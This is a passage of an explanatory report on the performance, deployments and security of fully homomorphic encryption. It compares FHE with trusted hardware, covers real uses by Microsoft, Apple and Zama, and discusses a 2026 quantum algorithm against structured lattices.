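Replies can also be short. Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan's 2011 paper, *Efficient Fully Homomorphic Encryption from (Standard) LWE*, showed how the server can shrink its final ciphertext before sending it by switching to a smaller modulus and fewer unknowns. In 2019, Gentry and Halevi, and separately Brakerski and three colleagues, shortened replies further with rate-1 FHE, in which a long encrypted answer is barely longer than its plaintext.

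In an LWE ciphertext (a, b), the random list a takes up nearly all the space, but many messages can share it if each has its own secret key and its own b. If 100,000 messages share a list of 1,000 numbers, the list adds only 1 percent to the space taken by the b values. If every number has 64 bits and the noise takes up 4 of them, each b can hold a 60-bit message, and the whole ciphertext is about 8 percent longer than the data. The server computes on large ciphertexts as usual and compresses the results at the end.

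### Noise control

The server spends most of its time on key switching and bootstrapping. *New Techniques for Fast and Shallow FHE Bootstrapping and Beyond* (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes bootstrapping's computation and latency as the main barrier to practical FHE.

One way to reduce the overhead is to refresh many messages together. FHEW and TFHE perform about one encrypted operation for each of the n numbers in the secret key, so refreshing a single message with n = 1,024 takes about 1,000 operations. In 2018, Micciancio and Jessica Sorrell proved that refreshing many messages together takes about 3^ρ · n^(1/ρ) · log n operations per message, where ρ is a whole number the designer chooses. This is a big saving for large enough n, but at n = 1,024 and ρ = 2 the formula gives 2,880 operations per message, more than refreshing the messages one by one.

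*Amortized Bootstrapping Revisited* reduced the formula to ρ · n^(1/ρ) in 2023, or 64 operations in the same example, which on paper is a 16-fold gain over separate refreshes. But the implementation needed keys of up to a hundred gigabytes and helped only with relatively large messages, according to *Fast amortized bootstrapping with small keys and polynomial noise overhead*.

In *Amortized Functional Bootstrapping in less than 7ms, with Õ(1) polynomial multiplications*, Liu and Wang (2023) reduced the work per message to a number of polynomial multiplications that grows only logarithmically. They measured 6.7 milliseconds per message for a look-up on 9-bit values. Paiva, De Micheli and colleagues (2025) still saw substantial overhead and a high rate of failed decryptions across this family of methods. Keys have become much smaller since then. In *Practical Amortized Bootstrapping for NTRU-Based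 FHE*, Lin and Wu (2026) use a bootstrapping key of 11 megabytes.

The largest practical gains have come from packed CKKS ciphertexts. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* compares table look-ups in CKKS with those in Zama's TFHE library on the same RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Message size | TFHE, one value | CKKS, full ciphertext | CKKS, per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2.16 ms | 5.24 ms for 16,384 values | 0.32 µs |
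| 4 bits | 4.03 ms | 16.6 ms for 32,768 values | 0.51 µs |
| 6 bits | 15.7 ms | 31.4 ms for 32,768 values | 0.96 µs |
| 8 bits | – | 51.5 ms for 65,536 values | 0.79 µs |

For single bits, CKKS handles about 78 times as many values per second as the fastest TFHE-style program on the same graphics card (3.13 million against 40,166). The table's gain of nearly 7,000-fold per value overstates the advantage, because it ignores the card's ability to refresh thousands of separate TFHE-style ciphertexts in parallel. The refreshed CKKS ciphertexts also cannot support a further multiplication, so the program has to do all its work through look-ups.

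Refreshing many values together doesn't help a program that has only one value to refresh and must wait for it before continuing. For such programs, Jain and colleagues made bootstrapping 4.5 to 7.5 times faster than in the OpenFHE library by using secret keys that consist mostly of zeros. With a second technique, which relies on a new variant of ring-LWE, they reduced the number of transforms that have to run one after another from more than 500 to 3. This should suit graphics processors, which are good at parallel work but bad at long sequences of steps.

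Adding processors speeds up the computation, but less than proportionally. Köstler and Guimarães note that ordinary CKKS bootstrapping of 32,768 numbers takes about nine seconds on one core and 1.09 seconds on 32, a speedup of about eight times. Their own method makes better use of many cores but does more work in total, and on a single thread an earlier method is faster in two of their four settings.

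### From single instructions to whole programs

Programmers would like to write ordinary code and leave these choices to a virtual machine, a simulated processor whose instructions work on encrypted data. In *SoK*, Bian, Guan and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 125 works on FHE from this point of view and found three types of machine. One handles a single value per instruction, another applies each instruction to a whole packed ciphertext, and a hybrid switches between the two. They tested eight instructions at various precisions and two complete programs, and concluded that the types differ in performance and usefulness.

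Processing encrypted values one at a time can be far slower per value than packing many together. CEA-List's processor, which handles one value at a time, needs 345 milliseconds to add two encrypted bytes. On a graphics card, the packed method above takes less than a microsecond per byte to look up a function of encrypted bytes. The hardware and the operations differ, but the gap is mostly because the packed method processes 65,536 bytes at once. A program that must read each record to find the address of the next would leave nearly all of those 65,536 places empty.

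Ordinary 64-bit words are also hard to handle, because programs use them for both arithmetic and logic. Gao and Zheng (2026), in *FHE for SIMD Arithmetic Logic Units with Amortized O(1) Bootstrapping per Ciphertext*, explain that existing schemes have to bootstrap repeatedly, and more often for longer words. In older schemes that work bit by bit, the work needed to multiply grows with the square of the word length. Gao and Zheng spread the bootstrappings over many ciphertexts, so that each ciphertext needs only a constant number on average. Their scheme multiplies 1.7 to 2 times as fast as the best earlier scheme, but only for programs with enough words to process together.

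*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports that multiplying a matrix by a vector took about 100,000 times longer under FHE than inside a confidential virtual machine, which relies on a TEE. This program loses no shortcuts under encryption, because it uses every number in the matrix anyway, has no branches and produces an answer of known size. The entire slowdown therefore comes from ciphertext size, noise control and software quality, so the test gives an idea of how much of FHE's overhead is reducible.

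### Which costs have a proven floor

Without preprocessing, the server has to read all the data, as Gentry argued, and no improvement in encryption can change this. The limits on stopping early and on the size of the answer are equally firm unless the client agrees to reveal something. Preprocessing removes the need to read everything, and no proof rules out tables much smaller than those of Lin and colleagues, as long as they are at least about as large as the database.

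Ciphertexts can't be shorter than the data they encode, at least when the data are already compressed. Hybrid uploads and rate-1 replies nearly reach that limit. This limit doesn't explain the much larger ciphertexts the server uses between upload and reply.

Nobody has proved that FHE must increase the work per operation by more than a constant factor. The 2012 theorem on polylogarithmic overhead already comes close to a constant factor for wide circuits. Cheon and Lee (2026), in *Encrypted Fixed-Point Multiplication in Quasilinear Complexity*, showed that the overhead can almost disappear in one special case, multiplying two very precise numbers. In standard CKKS, a number with n bits of precision needs a modulus of more than n bits, and the polynomials must lengthen in proportion to stay secure, so the number of steps grows at least as fast as n². Cheon and Lee instead encode the number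 in a polynomial with small coefficients. A multiplication then takes on the order of n log n steps without bootstrapping, the same as the best known method for plaintext, and only slightly more with it.

This applies only to enormous numbers. In the version with bootstrapping, the security parameter λ can be at most about n/(log n)³ for n-bit numbers. Ignoring constants, λ = 128 requires numbers of about a million bits, or 300,000 decimal digits. The one-time preparation may also take exponential time. The method is impractical for a loan company, but it shows that secrecy alone doesn't make multiplication computationally intensive.

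Nobody has proved that FHE needs noise, either. A scheme without noise would remove most of the server's work, but none found so far is both secure and efficient.

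## Who uses it, and what others chose instead

Most companies that compute on encrypted data have picked jobs so small that even a large overhead adds little to the cost. Kun's *FHE in Production* lists the three uses he could confirm: a password check by Microsoft and two look-up services by Apple. All three use BFV, an exact packed scheme, and avoid bootstrapping, so strictly speaking they are levelled, not fully homomorphic. Three is a minimum, because the newest dated entries are from 2024 and Kun deliberately leaves out blockchains.

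### Microsoft's password check

Since January 2021, Microsoft's Edge browser has been able to compare a user's saved passwords with a database of stolen ones. The check is designed to keep Microsoft from learning the user's passwords and to keep anyone from extracting the stolen ones. Microsoft Research's *Password Monitor* describes how it works.

1. The browser and the server together compute a hash (a scrambled version) of the username and password, using a function that only the server knows. The server doesn't see the password. The browser doesn't learn the function, so an attacker can't use it to test millions of guesses.
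2. The browser encrypts the hash under its own key and sends it, along with two bytes of a different hash of the username.
3. Those two bytes pick out one of 65,536 parts of the database. The server compares the encrypted hash with every entry in that part.
4. The server returns an encrypted yes or no, which the browser decrypts.

If the database holds 4 billion stolen credentials, Microsoft's illustrative figure, each part has about 60,000. Searching only one part takes a tiny fraction of the work of a full search, but it reveals 16 bits about the username to the server. In a service with 100 million users, about 1,500 would share any given pair of bytes.

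The comparison itself needs few successive multiplications. Microsoft built on a 2017 protocol by Hao Chen, Kim Laine and Peter Rindal, in which the server subtracts each stored value from the encrypted one and multiplies all the differences together. The product is zero if any entry matches. Multiplying 60,000 differences in pairs takes 16 successive rounds (a depth of 16), and the browser can reduce this by also sending encrypted powers of its value.

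Microsoft still offers the feature, but only on Windows and macOS. Its support page mentions hashing and encryption but doesn't name a scheme, so it doesn't confirm that the check still uses homomorphic encryption.

### Apple's look-ups

In July 2024, Apple announced that caller identification in iOS 18 would use homomorphic encryption. When a call comes from an unknown number, the phone encrypts the number and sends it to a third-party service with a database of callers. The service computes over the database and returns an encrypted entry. Apple (2024) describes the same method for finding a company's logo to show next to its email and, when a parent has restricted a child's phone, for checking web addresses against a list of adult sites. According to *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, the caller look-up uses BFV with 128-bit security against ordinary and quantum attacks.

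Apple's photo search has a harder task, because a photograph of the Eiffel Tower never exactly matches a stored one. A model on the phone finds the part of the picture that may show a landmark and turns it into a list of numbers, such that similar places have similar lists. The phone rounds the numbers to 8 bits each and encrypts them. The server multiplies the encrypted list by the list for each candidate landmark and adds up the products to get a similarity score. Since the server's own lists are unencrypted, it never has to multiply two ciphertexts. The phone decrypts the scores, and a second model on the phone chooses the best match.

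Rishi and Mughees (2025) explained in *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* why encryption alone was not enough. Apple wanted to handle tens of thousands of queries per second, with less than a megabyte of traffic per query and a few megabytes of storage on the phone. The index was too large to download, because 5 million entries take up 1.2 gigabytes. Tiptoe, an academic system from 2023 that compares every query with every entry under encryption, would handle only 909 queries per second on 10,000 processor cores, with 17.4 megabytes of traffic per query.

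Apple solved this by grouping similar landmarks into clusters. The phone finds the nearest cluster and sends its identity to the server, which searches only that cluster. The choice of cluster could reveal what is in the photo, so phones also send fake queries at random times, and a relay run by another company hides the phones' network addresses. With the same 3.2 million entries and 10,000 assumed cores, this system handles more than 25,000 queries per second with 0.56 megabytes of traffic each, including the overhead of the fake queries.

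That is less than 0.4 core-seconds per search, compared with 11 for Tiptoe. If a core rents for 4 cents an hour, a thousand searches cost less than half a cent.

Differential privacy, a statistical guarantee with two parameters, now protects the cluster choice in place of encryption. Apple sets the first parameter, ε, to 0.8, which means that swapping one user's photo library for another changes the probability of anything the server observes by a factor of at most e^0.8, or about 2.2. The second, δ, is roughly the probability that this limit fails. Apple's 2024 article gives δ as one in a million, and the 2025 talk gives it as one in a billion.

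The evaluation key makes up most of each request. The phone sends it every time because a key stored on the server would link the user's queries to each other. Resending the key is feasible only because the computation is so simple. The encrypted chatbot Bel-0 would need about 80,000 times as much data for its keys alone.

In March 2025, Rishi and Mughees said several such features were running on over a billion devices. They didn't say how many queries the features handled, and the device figure includes phones whose owners never use the search.

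### Encrypted balances on Ethereum

On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, many computers keep copies of the same ledger and anyone can check every transaction, so anyone can also see how much each account holds. Zama's protocol encrypts balances and transaction amounts with TFHE. Because TFHE bootstraps constantly, this is the one large deployment that is fully homomorphic in the strict sense.

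A transfer requires very little computation. The program checks under encryption whether the sender has enough money and sets the amount to zero if not. It then subtracts the amount from one balance and adds it to the other. Servers outside the blockchain do this work, while Ethereum stores only references to the ciphertexts. Several servers run the same operations, and the majority result counts. Because the ciphertexts are public, anyone can repeat the computation to check that a server ran the correct program.

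All balances share one public key. According to Zama's litepaper, several operators each hold a piece of the matching secret key and decrypt results jointly. They must also run their software inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE. Operators who pooled their pieces could read every balance, however strong the encryption is.

Zama launched the protocol on Ethereum around the end of 2025. Its first production application was an auction of Zama's own token from January 21 to 24, 2026, according to Zama's *$118M Committed for the First Encrypted ICO on Ethereum* (2026). Bidders published their price and encrypted the amount they wanted, and the program calculated the final price from the encrypted bids. The Block's *Zama lists token, debuts privacy metric* put the encrypted value at more than $121 million. The auction is good evidence that the system can handle real traffic, but weaker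 evidence of outside demand, since the bidders came to buy Zama's token.

Later uses give a better idea of demand. In June 2026, Zama and two partners opened a lending fund with encrypted deposits, according to Zama's press release *Zama Launches USDC Confidential Lending* (Brave New Coin, 2026). Zama's next press release reported that the fund had grown to $40 million within seven weeks and that Zama was adding 16 more such products (*Zama Opens Confidential Access to DeFi's Existing Yield Venues*, Brave New Coin, 2026).

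In its litepaper, Zama gave its speed as over 20 transactions per second on each blockchain. That is enough for Ethereum, which handles about 15, but not for the 25,000 that Zama cites for Visa. The Defiant's *Zama CEO Claims 1,000 Confidential Transfers Per Second on GPUs* reports a much higher figure from a test, and the company plans to bring that speed into live use by the end of the year.

Kun refuses to count blockchain uses until people adopt them "for something besides crime, scams, and price speculation". He is judging the value of the applications, but Zama's protocol is a harder test of whether FHE can run in production than anything on his list.

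### Banks, hospitals and government agencies

Vendors often name finance, health and government as their main markets, but Kun could not confirm a single production system in any of them. He found several claims:

- A veterans' organisation wrote in 2023 that the US Department of Homeland Security was using a search tool from Duality Technologies. The organisation doesn't speak for the department.
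- The company Tune Insight said in 2021 that Swiss university hospitals had deployed its product, which combines homomorphic encryption with other methods. How much the hospitals use the encryption is unclear.
- The Korean company CryptoLab signed a three-year contract in 2023 to supply CKKS software to Macrogen, a genomics company.

Pilot projects are better documented. In one, Mastercard and a Singapore government agency simulated a bank asking foreign banks whether an account number was high-risk. The bank encrypted only its query, and matching it against a million rows of plaintext took about 100 seconds. In another, Duality and a Tel Aviv hospital analysed the survival of 623 cancer patients, and each statistical test took one to three minutes.

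Google uses a simpler kind of encryption for business statistics. Its Private Join and Compute program calculates how much of a shop's revenue came from online advertisements, without the shop and the advertising platform sharing their customer records with each other. A Google cryptographer said in 2022 that the company used it routinely. Kun leaves it off his list because it only adds encrypted numbers, which Paillier's scheme could already do in 1999.

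### Paying for encryption on a small share of the work

| Service | In use since | Scheme | Computed under encryption | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Password Monitor | 2021 | BFV | Comparison with about 60,000 entries | Not published |
| Apple caller, logo and web look-ups | 2024 | BFV | Retrieval of one database entry | Part of over a billion devices |
| Apple photo search | 2024 | BFV | Similarity scores within one cluster | Built for over 25,000 queries per second |
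| Zama's protocol | Around the end of 2025 | TFHE | Comparisons, additions and subtractions | Over 20 transactions per second |

All these services run short computations on small inputs. For most of them, a delay is also acceptable. A phone can label photos overnight, and a password check can run in the background, though a caller look-up has to finish while the phone is ringing. The companies running these services also gain nothing from seeing the data. Microsoft has no use for a customer's bank password, and holding it would only create a risk.

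The services also keep most of their work outside the encryption. Suppose a program costs 1 unit to run on plaintext, and a share f of that cost comes from steps that need encryption, which makes them k times as expensive. The other steps still cost 1 − f, and the encrypted ones cost fk. The total is

1 + f(k − 1).

With f = 0.1 percent and k = 1,000, the total is 1.999, so a thousandfold overhead only doubles the bill.

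| Share of the work under encryption | Overhead 1,000 | Overhead 30,000 | Overhead 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.01 | 1.3 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 31 | 1,001 |
| 1% | 11 | 301 | 10,001 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

If encryption makes work k times slower, the encrypted share of the work, f, can be at most 1/(k − 1) without more than doubling the total computing bill. Google's encrypted recommender has a 30,000-fold slowdown on a processor, and at that rate only 0.0033 percent of the work can be encrypted.

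Not every program can be split this way. The server can't decrypt intermediate results, so any plaintext step that uses private data has to run on the user's device. Apple can split its program because a phone can recognise that a picture contains a landmark. In a language model, almost every step depends on the prompt, so unless the phone runs most of the model, f is close to 100 percent and the computation has nearly the full overhead.

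Kun (2026) adds two conditions from his search for uses at Google. One is that a service should not have too many users at once, because each needs separate evaluation keys, which take up about 40 GiB for the largest HEIR demonstrations. He estimates that hard drives for a million users would cost $250,000, but his drive size and price give about 2,150 drives and just over $1 million, which is still only about a dollar per user. The tighter limit is the time it takes to load a user's keys into a GPU, which he puts at hundreds of milliseconds. The GPU can't serve anyone else while those keys fill its memory.

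The other condition is that the server shouldn't need the answer. A door lock that checks an encrypted fingerprint can't act on the result, because only the visitor can decrypt it, and she might lie. She could prove mathematically that she decrypted it honestly, but this adds computation.

Kun's candidate uses that pass these tests include a manufacturer diagnosing faults in a customer's factory machine and two businesses computing joint statistics. One practitioner told him that nobody minds if a monthly report takes a week to compute.

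### Sealed hardware for AI

Large AI companies that wanted to offer private cloud models chose hardware protection, in the form of trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE decrypts data inside a protected part of the processor and memory, where the program runs on plaintext at nearly normal speed. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which the user's device can check before it sends anything.

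Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too large for an iPhone's own models. It seals whole servers, built on Apple's chips, rather than a region of a processor. The servers are meant to keep nothing after they answer, and Apple publishes their software for outsiders to inspect. WhatsApp announced Private Processing in April 2025 to summarise messages and suggest replies inside TEEs. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models in sealed hardware. Google promises that nobody but the user can access personal data, "not even Google".

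This protection slows computation only slightly. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues compared the speed of language models on Nvidia's H100 GPU with its confidential mode on and off. The slowdown was below 7 percent for most typical queries and close to zero for large models and long texts, because nearly all of it came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. By the formula above, FHE that runs 30,000 times slower than ordinary computation would keep the slowdown to 7 percent only if it covered about 0.0002 percent of the work.

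Attestation also shows users which program is handling their data. FHE does not, so Bel-0's users have no proof that the server is running the promised model.

But a TEE protects data only as long as its hardware is secure, so users have to trust the chip maker's design and the keys that sign the attestations. With FHE, an operator could own every machine involved and still be unable to read the data, as long as the mathematical assumptions hold and the secret key stays with the user.

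### Attacks on TEEs in 2025 and 2026

Side-channel attacks on TEEs infer secrets from traces such as timing or patterns of memory use. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (May 2026), Gascón and Raykova cite two such attacks, SNPeek on AMD's technology and TDXray on Intel's, and expect researchers to keep finding new ones.

In autumn 2025, three research teams attacked the connection between the processor and its memory. One attack, Battering RAM, needed a device that cost about $50. Another, TEE.fail, needed less than $1,000 of equipment and worked on current DDR5 memory. The TEE.fail team recovered keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one.

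TEE.fail and the third attack, WireTap, exploited the fact that writing the same data to the same memory address always produced the same ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali had warned against this weakness in 1982. Chip makers had accepted it because randomized encryption of the whole memory takes more space and time.

All three attacks need physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks. This is a serious gap, because a data centre's operator has that access and a TEE is supposed to keep the operator out. Kun, who is not a hardware specialist, writes that some of his colleagues break such systems for a living, and that the way they talk about the systems doesn't inspire confidence.

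Companies still use TEEs despite these attacks. An attacker needs physical access to the right machine, which guards and cameras make harder to get, and even imperfect hardware adds some protection beyond a promise.

### Other substitutes

Multi-party computation splits each user's data into random-looking shares and gives them to different operators. No operator can read the data from one share, but together they can compute a result. The arithmetic takes much less computation than FHE, but the operators have to exchange many messages, and users have to trust them not to pool their shares. Google has used a related method to add up statistics from phones. According to Gascón and Raykova, use of that method stayed limited because phones had to remain online through several rounds of messages.

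Their newer version needs only one message from each phone. The phones encrypt their data with a lattice scheme that allows addition, and the server adds up the ciphertexts inside a TEE. Breaking the TEE would expose only encrypted data, and computing a sum this way avoids the overhead of general FHE. Google plans to use this version to measure how well Android's on-device safety filters work.

Companies can also avoid the cloud by processing data on the user's device. In late 2024, Google Maps moved its location history onto users' phones, which Kun attributes partly to American police demanding the records of everyone who had been near a crime scene. On-device processing protects the user completely from the server, but it requires a capable phone and a provider willing to put its model on it.

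The most common substitute is a contract. The provider can read the data but promises not to misuse it, and the customer relies on the law and the provider's reputation. This requires no extra computation, but it gives no technical protection against a dishonest employee, a break-in or a court order.

### Why use is still narrow

Apple's choices are the best evidence that the amount of computation affects whether companies use homomorphic encryption. In the summer of 2024, Apple announced homomorphic encryption for small look-ups and sealed servers for AI models. The customers, cryptographers, state of the standards and privacy policy were the same in both cases, and the main difference was the amount of computation. Google made a similar choice when it put Gemini in sealed hardware while its own engineers were building an FHE compiler.

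Full encrypted search was at least ten times slower than Apple's target for photo search, and Apple launched the feature with a method that needed 27 times less computation per query.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the limited use of FHE by banks and hospitals. If a bank made 10,000 checks a day and each took one machine 100 seconds, as in the Mastercard trial, it would need about 12 machines. Kun notes that in the Tel Aviv study, anonymising the hospital's data for sharing without FHE would have taken far more effort than the encryption. Both projects were affordable at their size, but neither is known to have become a regular service.

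FHE may be little used because it is difficult to program. Viand (2023) argued in *Useable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that the complexity of building efficient applications was holding back deployment. Kun (2023) wrote in *Google's Recent FHE Work and Starting HEIR* that teams interested in FHE had large existing programs in which the private steps were mixed with code that couldn't run under encryption. In August 2026, Kun still thought that converting a program by hand took a team of cryptographers. Microsoft, Apple and Zama have such teams, but most hospitals don't. Difficulty can't explain why Google chose TEEs for Gemini, though, and it will become a weaker explanation if compilers improve and hospitals still don't use FHE.

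The evidence on demand for privacy is thin. Kun's *FHE and the Public* collects reactions to Apple's photo search, which Apple had switched on by default. In December 2024, the developer Jeff Johnson objected that data are private only if they stay on the device, and said he had never wanted to search for landmarks. His post reached the top of the discussion site Hacker News. Most commenters argued about consent, and many seemed not to understand that Apple received only ciphertext. Evan Boehs, who studied the protocol in detail, decided to keep the feature but thought Apple should have asked first.

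The commenters on the technology site cared a lot about privacy, but the encryption did little to reassure them. They aren't typical customers, though, and their complaints don't show what anyone would pay. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have spent money on sealed hardware, which is better evidence that companies see some demand for privacy. But that spending doesn't show that customers would pay thousands of times more for FHE's stronger guarantee. *Open, Application-Driven FHE for Ethereum* lists performance, key management and the search for uses that justify the extra cost among the reasons for slow adoption.

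Microsoft and Apple launched their services without waiting for the ISO/IEC 28033 standard to be finished. According to Smart (2026), in *TFHE (FHE), ZHEnith (ZK) and Nexus (MPC)*, the US standards agency NIST was still at an early stage in January 2026, when Zama intended to submit TFHE to NIST's call for cryptographic methods that split a key among several parties.

Standards may matter more to banks and hospitals, which have to justify new technology to regulators. The Mastercard report listed regulatory questions that the partners would have to settle before production. If the lack of a standard is the main obstacle, some of these pilots should become regular services within a few years of a standard being published. So far, there is no evidence to show whether the obstacle is the missing standard or weak demand in those industries.

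### The case for faster adoption

Duality Technologies, which sells FHE software, argues in *Is FHE Fast Enough for Enterprise Workloads?* (2026) that speed is no longer the main obstacle for many businesses. It claims that FHE has become 1,000 to 10,000 times faster in five years, and it points to fraud scores that can take up to ten seconds and reports that run overnight. Its recommendation to start with such jobs fits the existing deployments well.

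Duality's claim of a thousandfold speedup in five years is harder to accept, because Duality doesn't name the programs or machines it compares. On ordinary processors, the time to refresh one bit fell only 29-fold between 2016 and 2025. A thousandfold gain would normally also require new hardware, and Intel's HERACLES, the only manufactured chip with measured speedups in that range, is not for sale. In *FHE in Production*, Tsabary (2026) still ranked performance as the biggest obstacle, ahead of usability and integration with other systems, and proposed designing FHE programs around GPUs from the start.

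The number of users has grown from almost nothing. In 2021 there was one confirmed consumer service. Apple added several in 2024, Zama's protocol went live around the end of 2025, and Belfort and Niobium opened early versions of their platforms in 2026. Kun argues that FHE turns a conflict between privacy and useful features into a question of cost, and that this cost is falling quickly. Most people who make this case build or sell the technology, but Apple's adoption is stronger evidence because Apple sells phones and could have left the features out.

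Some supporters of FHE recommend using it alongside TEEs. Duality advises customers to encrypt only the most sensitive steps and run the rest in plaintext or in TEEs. Its co-founder Shafi Goldwasser, whose 1982 work with Micali set the modern standard for encryption, expects cryptography to become more important as AI spreads. She describes the most powerful protection as cryptography "combined with secure hardware" (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

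## What the speed rests on: structured lattices and the quantum algorithm of November 2026

FHE protects data better than sealed hardware only if its mathematical assumptions hold. The security of all the fast schemes depends on the hardness of ring-LWE, a version of learning with errors with extra algebraic structure. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, every proposal for an FHE standard relies on lattice problems. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits ring-LWE's structure. The algorithm can't break any encryption in use, but it raises the question of how much slower FHE would be without that structure.

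### The price of unstructured LWE

With fast transforms, multiplying two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each takes about 1.6 million small steps for each prime. The equivalent operation in plain LWE multiplies a list of 65,536 numbers by a square table and takes about 2,700 times as many steps.

Ring-LWE saves far more on evaluation keys. After multiplying two ciphertexts, the server needs an encryption of every product of two parts of the secret. In ring-LWE the secret is a single polynomial s, so the only product is s². A plain LWE secret of 65,536 separate numbers has 2.1 billion products, and the encryption of each one is a list of 65,537 numbers.

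Module-LWE is a compromise in which the secret consists of k shorter polynomials. The key then contains encryptions of k(k + 1)/2 products, and each encryption has k + 1 polynomials, 1/k as long as those in ring-LWE. The key is therefore ((k + 1)/2)² times as large as in ring-LWE. The table applies this formula to a 60-megabyte key, the largest in Kim and colleagues' chip design. The modulus and the total number of unknowns are the same in every row, so attacks that don't use the structure are about equally hard.

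| Polynomials in the secret (k) | Coefficients in each | Values per ciphertext | Key for multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ring-LWE) | 65,536 | 32,768 | 60 MB |
| 4 | 16,384 | 8,192 | 375 MB |
| 16 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 4.3 GB |
| 256 | 256 | 128 | 1 TB |
| 65,536 (plain LWE) | 1 | 1 | 64,000 TB |

Most of the plain LWE key is random, so the server could regenerate that part from a seed, cutting storage to about 1 terabyte. But the server would still have to produce and process all 64,000 terabytes for each multiplication.

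GSW, the scheme with matrices as ciphertexts, needs no such key, and TFHE uses its ring version for bootstrapping. Without the ring, TFHE's lookup table would no longer fit in one polynomial. The server would need 1,024 separate ciphertexts and would have to update all of them for each of the 500 key bits. By a rough count, each update would take 2 billion multiplications instead of 40,000. At the same speed per multiplication, a refresh that took 13 milliseconds would take about 11 minutes. Processors are good at this kind of matrix arithmetic, so careful code might be several times faster, but TFHE would still lose much of the speed gained since 2010, when a refresh took half an hour.

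The 2012 formulas for levelled schemes also imply a large gap, about 1.6 million-fold per gate at a depth of 10.

Ordinary encryption would lose much less without structured lattices. FrodoKEM, a key-exchange method based on plain LWE, has a public key of 9,616 bytes at its lowest security level, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM, its structured counterpart. A browser could still work with a key 12 times as large, but Bel-0 would be unusable if it ran a million times more slowly.

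### A quasi-polynomial algorithm

One of Anthropic's Claude models found the new algorithm. The company showed it to several cryptographers on November 16 and published it on November 30. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which includes some of those cryptographers, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. According to the assessment, the algorithm solves certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of ring-LWE and module-LWE. It works in rings where xⁿ = −1 and n is a power of two, and most FHE software uses these rings.

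Leaving aside polynomial factors, the running time is

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the degree of the ring (the number of coefficients in a polynomial), k is the rank (the number of polynomial components) and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank this is n^O(log n), which is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

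Cryptographers had not expected such an algorithm. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks on lattice encryption make essentially no use of its algebraic structure, so structured lattices are as hard to break with them as generic ones. Designers choose parameters on that basis. At extremely large degrees, the new algorithm makes structured lattices easier to break than generic ones of similar size.

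In 2016 Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev completed a line of work showing that a quantum computer could efficiently break Smart and Vercauteren's 2010 FHE scheme in the same kind of ring. That scheme relied on rank-one lattices, and the attack did not extend to ring-LWE, which involves higher ranks. The November algorithm covers small ranks above one.

The new algorithm is useless at practical sizes. NIST has two main lattice standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. CIRG found that attacking them with the algorithm takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of reach, and called the scale "galactic". Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of either standard.

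Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. Other results in its collection strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that the mainstream unstructured systems can resist quantum computers. How much the failed attempts show depends on how hard Anthropic tried. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

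### How cryptographers reacted

Aaronson had objected to structured lattices since NIST chose its standards in 2022. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), written hours before the paper appeared, he recalled asking colleagues "why dance on the ledge?" when larger keys would allow them to use a less structured problem. He expected the field to fall back on generic LWE. After seeing the paper, he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on ring-LWE and module-LWE encryption may depend strongly on whether somebody can improve that part (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

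Opinions differ on how much the attack can be improved. Anthropic told reporters that the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two NIST standards, but that the method could not be extended into a practical threat. KQED's *Anthropic Has Found a Theoretical Way to Crack Advanced Encryption* (2026) reported that experts thought it might never be usable. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, but does not know whether they will affect practical systems.

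CIRG's caution seems justified, given how quickly AI models have been finding attacks. In July, according to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, its model Mythos took 60 hours to improve the best attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The improved attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, and it too exploited the structure of a power-of-two ring.

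The unstructured fallback has also faced claimed attacks. In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper on a quantum attack that would have broken essentially all lattice-based FHE schemes, according to Communications of the ACM. Eight days later Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a fatal mistake on page 37. Schneier reported in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that Adi Shamir still thought the paper psychologically significant, because it showed how much remained to be discovered. Gentry was less impressed, since the attack didn't work. In *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, fprox pointed out that another attack, claimed in August 2026, would have affected FHE schemes based on LWE. fprox later added "update: No!" to the title.

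### Why FHE is more exposed than the new standards

CIRG and Ryan discuss the NIST standards, not FHE, so the consequences for FHE are inferences from the running time. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, the number of components. CKKS, BGV and BFV usually have one component and raise n instead, up to 65,536 for deep computations. The new algorithm makes raising n less effective.

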